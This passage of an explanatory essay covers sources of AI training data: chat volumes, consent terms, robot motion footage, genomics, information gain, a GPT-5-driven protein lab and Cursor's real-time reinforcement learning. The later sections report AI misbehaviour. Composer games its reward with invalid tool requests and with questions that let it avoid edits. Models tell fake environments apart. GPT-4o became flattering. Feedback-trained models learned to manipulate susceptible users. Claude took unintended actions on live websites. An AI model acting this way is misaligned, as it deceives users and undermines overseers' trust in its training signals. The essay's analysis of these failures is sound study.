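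| Automated laboratory | Almost 150,000 measurements in six months | Mostly chemicals and disposable equipment | 20 hours for a reaction, about three weeks for a round |
| Sky survey (Rubin Observatory) | About 20 terabytes a night | Hundreds of millions of dollars to build | About a minute for an alert, after ten years of construction |

### Counting conversations

ChatGPT received about a billion prompts a day in December 2024 and 2.5 billion by mid-2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reported more than 3 billion a day in August 2025. More recent announcements give the number of users instead of messages. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, an increase of 200 million in 60 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

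The older figures allow an estimate of the current number of messages. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an OpenAI study in which about 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. At that rate, 1.2 billion people would send 4.4 billion messages a day. The August 2025 count, which also covers business accounts, implies 5.1 billion. Both estimates could be too low, because OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

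Search figures provide a rough check. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a statement by OpenAI's Adam Fry that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Google handled about 14 billion searches a day in 2025, so a fifth would be 2.8 billion. Fry's count leaves out ordinary requests for writing and code, so a total of 4 to 5 billion requests a day is plausible.

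Assuming an average of 50 tokens per message, ChatGPT users write 80T to 95T tokens a year. That is nearly as much as all the good text on the indexed web, but much of it is repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates from *WildChat-4.8M*, a public collection of chats, and had about 1.02 million English conversations left. A filter for frequently repeated wording reduced these to 248,000. Some of the repetition may have come from automated traffic, since *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later part of the collection and used only conversations from before September 2024. If a quarter of ChatGPT messages passed such a filter, they would provide a little over 20T tokens a year.

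The messages also contain fewer new facts than one would expect from their number. In OpenAI's study, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and asked the model to do something in 40%, so most of the information went from the model to the user. Messages are more useful for training when users correct the model or report what happened when someone followed its advice.

Google's traffic is even larger. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers who build on Google's models send and receive nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 46T a day, slightly more than the largest training set any developer has disclosed. But programs often resend the same document or conversation with each request, and models write much of the rest. Google's terms also bar it from training on paying developers' traffic.

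### The terms for training on chats

Whether a company may train on a conversation depends mostly on the type of account. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from its free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opted out. By default, it did not train on data from business and education plans or from developers using its programming interface.

Under a policy change in August 2025, Anthropic asked people on its free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. The switch allowing this was on by default. If they agree, Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change does not apply to business customers. Google uses conversations in the Gemini app to improve its services while the user's activity setting is on, and human reviewers read some of them.

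These terms give developers many conversations about homework, recipes and health, but by default they exclude much of the private company knowledge that is hardest to find elsewhere. They also give the companies with the most users a large advantage over outside researchers. *WildChat* (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats, and collected a million conversations with 2.5 million exchanges in about a year. At the estimated current rate, ChatGPT receives that many messages in less than a minute.

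OpenMined notes that companies are also looking for new ways to observe what people do, such as web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity that could record searches, clicks and shopping decisions. A purchase or return may reveal more about the quality of advice than a polite reply would.

### Recording physical work

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from, because people rarely record exactly how their hands move while they work. Companies are now paying for such recordings. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, has gig workers film tasks from their own point of view and says three leading AI labs are among its customers. Mecka AI recruits people to wear motion sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

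Demand is growing quickly. One American supplier of robot data asks the Korean company Twelve Labs to analyse at least 7.3 million hours of video a year, according to *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026). Those hours would come to about 3T visual tokens with the encoding Hwang and colleagues used for YouTube clips. YouTube holds more than 300 times as many hours, though most of its videos don't show someone's hands at work.

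Filming an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan, and preparing it for training costs another 500 to 700 yuan, according to an unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). At those prices, filming and preparing 7.3 million hours would cost roughly $600 million to $800 million. Suppliers also have trouble reselling footage because they prepare it for a particular customer.

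Some companies give part of their data away. Lightwheel has released 100,000 hours of first-person video. Paxton (2026) says in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* that the video covers tasks from cleaning to construction. In November 2026, NVIDIA released another 100,000 hours from a collection of a million. The NVIDIA recordings track the position of the head and hands, which makes it easier to translate a person's movements into a robot's.

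A video of someone tightening a bolt does not record how hard the person turns it or how the bolt feels. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, points out that it also doesn't show the limits of any particular robot's motors. In *EgoScale*, for example, training on human video improved a robot's performance, but the researchers also used matching demonstrations by people and robots, followed by more training on the robot itself.

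Generalist AI, an American robotics company, has gone furthest with this combination. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes its first large model, which learned from 270,000 hours of recordings of people and machines handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company found that the model's error in predicting the next movement fell predictably as the number of recordings grew, much as a language model's loss falls with more text.

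The next model, GEN-1, was trained from scratch on half a million hours of recorded data. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 250 years to record that much. After that training, GEN-1 needed only about an hour of data from a particular robot to learn a new task. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that it succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for its predecessor, and worked up to three times as fast.

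These figures come from the company, which also redesigned the model between versions, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the extra recordings. Generalist AI says that GEN-1 doesn't solve all tasks. Even with a 99% success rate, a robot that does a task 500 times a day would fail about five times. Perhaps the most encouraging result is that an hour of robot data was enough, which suggests that cheap recordings can supply most of the training data and robots need to supply relatively little.

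### What happened to the flood of genomic data

Scientific instruments were supposed to produce far more data than any of these sources. In 2015, Zachary Stephens and colleagues predicted in *PLOS Biology* that genomics would need 2 to 40 exabytes (2 to 40 million terabytes) of new storage a year by 2025. They expected scientists to have sequenced between 100 million and 2 billion human genomes by then.

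The public record is much smaller. In December 2023, the Sequence Read Archive, the main public collection of raw sequencing data, held about 50 quadrillion DNA letters. Even at one byte per letter, the whole archive would fill 0.05 exabytes, a fortieth of the lowest forecast for a single year. The total amount of sequencing data is unknown because hospitals and companies keep a lot of it private, but the largest public projects have each sequenced hundreds of thousands of people rather than hundreds of millions.

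More storage would not have meant proportionally more knowledge. A sequencing machine typically reads each part of a person's genome about 30 times to correct its errors, which produces some 90 billion letters. That person's DNA differs from the standard reference genome at only 4 to 5 million places, or about one for every 20,000 letters the machine reads. The repeated readings make the result more reliable, but training a model on all of them would mostly repeat the same sequence.

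### How much one experiment can tell

Data is better measured by how much it reduces uncertainty about a question than by its volume. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. But if a laboratory can test mixtures, it can combine half of the chemicals and learn from one test which half contains the right one. Each further test halves the remaining candidates, so ten tests are enough.

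The laboratory can even run all ten tests on the same day. It gives each chemical a different ten-digit binary number, from 0000000000 to 1111111111, and prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit position. Each mixture contains every chemical whose number has a 1 in that position. If the mixture kills the bacterium, the effective chemical's number has a 1 in that position. Otherwise, it has a 0.

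Statisticians measure the value of a test before running it with its expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ | y)

θ is the unknown answer and y is the result of the test. H measures uncertainty in bits, and the average covers every possible result, weighted by its probability. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, H(θ) is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The table shows the gain from a first test on groups of different sizes.

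| Chemicals in the mixture | Chance that it works | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.011 bits |
| 32 | 3% | 0.20 bits |
| 128 | 12.5% | 0.54 bits |
| 512 | 50% | 1 bit |

Testing a single chemical will almost certainly give a negative result, so it provides about a ninetieth as much information as testing half of them together. A test with a completely predictable result provides no information, however many times it is recorded. So a million records of a factory running normally may reveal less about what causes breakdowns than a few deliberate changes to the settings.

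If tests give the wrong answer 10% of the time, a half-and-half test provides only 0.53 bits, and the laboratory will need at least 19 tests on average to be nearly certain. Real chemicals can also interfere with one another in a mixture, and several of them may work, or none may.

Expected information gain also depends on which explanations are considered. Someone who leaves out the correct one will choose experiments to distinguish between wrong ones. The measure also gives every bit equal weight, though one bit about whether a drug is safe matters more than one bit about its colour.

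### A laboratory run by GPT-5

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that sells automated laboratory services, tested how well a language model could choose experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. Making proteins this way requires the contents of broken-up bacteria, DNA with instructions for the protein, and a mixture of salts, sugars and other ingredients. There are far too many possible recipes to test them all.

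GPT-5 wrote recipes to be tested in plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate could hold 78 recipes, with four copies of each. Software rejected any design the laboratory could not carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured the protein by its fluorescence. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What GPT-5 had to work with |
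|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | What it had learned in training |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of the previous round |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | The internet, analysis software, a leading rival recipe, and better DNA and cell material |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same as in round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Much the same, with designs graded by a rubric that experts had written |

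Including follow-up tests, the laboratory tried about 36,000 recipes in six months. The best one made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated for the best earlier recipe. About half the saving came from cheaper ingredients, and the rest from a 27% higher yield.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in round 3, after Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and cell material and GPT-5 had received the rival recipe. The $698 figure comes from another team's published results rather than a side-by-side test. A fairer comparison would give human experts or ordinary optimisation software the same laboratory and the same number of plates.

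In the early rounds, another language model graded the designs before the experiments. Both high-graded and low-graded designs produced top recipes, so the grades did not clearly predict which designs would work. In this case, the experiments provided information that the grading model did not have.

The data was also tiny by pretraining standards. Written out as text, all the recipes and results would probably come to around ten million tokens, less than a millionth of the text in MAI-Thinking-1's training run. The data was valuable because nobody had tried most of the recipes before.

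The best recipe for one protein may need more work before it suits another, though. When the researchers used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six, and a separate method detected nine.

Time was a tighter limit than the number of wells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that progress in biology depends on experiments that take time and money. Running 20-hour reactions back to back allows at most about 440 rounds a year. AlphaZero played its 44 million games of chess in less than half the time of one such reaction. More robots would let a laboratory test more recipes at once, but they wouldn't speed up the reaction.

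In practice, the last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. Staff still prepared and loaded the ingredients, wrote the robots' instructions and tracked down new chemicals. The measurements were also noisy. In the first round, they varied by more than 40% between identical mixtures on some plates. After staff changed several stock solutions to make the robots' dispensing more accurate, the typical variation on a plate fell to 17%.

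### Why acting can reveal causes

The protein experiment also shows how easily data can mislead. In round 5, recipes with the chemical spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising the cell's machinery. But GPT-5 had chosen the recipes, and it may have added spermidine mostly to ones that were already good. Smith and colleagues say GPT-5's explanations, including the one for spermidine, are plausible but need further testing.

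An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a mixture with enough buffer, which keeps the acidity steady, yields 0.3 grams and one without enough yields 0.1, while spermidine has no effect at all. If 90% of the recipes with spermidine have enough buffer but only 10% of the others do, the averages are

with spermidine: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28

without spermidine: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12

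Spermidine seems to more than double the yield, although it has no effect on it. A bigger archive of similar recipes would only make the estimate of this misleading difference more precise.

Now suppose the laboratory tosses a coin for each recipe to decide whether to add spermidine. Recipes with and without it will have enough buffer about equally often. If half of each group does, both groups average 0.2 grams, and the false effect disappears. In general, where b is any other factor that affects the result,

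what observation shows = sum over b of (average result with spermidine and b) × P(b | spermidine)

what intervention shows = sum over b of (average result with spermidine and b) × P(b)

The formulas differ only in the last term. Random assignment breaks the link between spermidine and everything else in the recipe, including factors nobody thought to measure. Observation can sometimes give the right answer too. If the records include the amount of buffer, an analyst can compare recipes with the same amount, but can't do this for a factor missing from the records.

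Chat logs have the same weakness. People may thank a chatbot more often after short answers because short answers are better, or because easy questions tend to get short answers. A company can find out which by giving shorter answers to randomly chosen users. Few outside researchers can do this, since they only have the finished conversations.

### A product that learns from its users

Cursor, whose autocomplete model learns from its users, also uses their live reactions to train Composer, its model for writing code. Its engineers described the method in Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Each cycle has four steps:

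1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version.
2. Software turns their reactions into rewards. For example, it is a good sign if a programmer keeps an edit and a bad sign if the next message is a complaint.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters.
4. The new version takes a set of standard tests, and Cursor releases it if it hasn't become worse.

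The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the data should come from the model being trained. Reactions to an old version may concern mistakes that the new one no longer makes. Cursor says an earlier system for its autocomplete model took only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next one.

Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. Edits by the improved Composer stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These are small gains from a very large amount of data. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that they need large batches to make any progress. A programmer may delete a good edit because the project has changed, or keep a bad one without noticing the error.

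The model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as one to open a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

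Both faults were easy to recognise once someone looked. Cursor argues that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, where it simply raises the model's score. That is true for programmers, who soon find out whether their code runs, but less so for someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a difficult decision and may never learn whether the advice was good.

### Simulated users and real ones

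Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments. A programmer's computer is fairly easy to copy, but Jackson and colleagues found it much harder to simulate the person using it. The copy may not be good enough either. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment. It could then learn habits that it uses only there.

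Even a physical test can be a poor guide to results under real conditions. GPT-5's cheapest protein recipe yielded 3.04 grams a litre in two-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells where it was first tested, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe yielded more than twice as much in the wells but about the same in the tubes, so a laboratory that relied only on the wells could have picked the wrong one.

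Training on real users avoids these mismatches, but it can reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Small-scale tests had suggested users liked the new version.

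A model may also treat some users differently from others. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Neither average satisfaction scores nor a check of a few typical conversations would reveal this.

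### Mistakes in the real world

An agent that learns by acting will sometimes make mistakes. A developer can restart a game or simulation, but may be unable to restore a deleted file, repair a broken machine or take back a message to a stranger. Cursor's standard tests catch some faults before release, but the rest reach programmers.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. These evaluations test models rather than train them, but an agent learning on live websites would pose the same risk and would probably make more mistakes early on. Training on copies of the websites would be safer, but the agent would then be learning from a simulation.

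Developers can limit the harm by letting agents act only where mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse. In the protein experiments, for example, GPT-5 could choose ingredients and amounts, but software checked every plate against fixed limits, and Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. One of them was lost because a unit-conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars.
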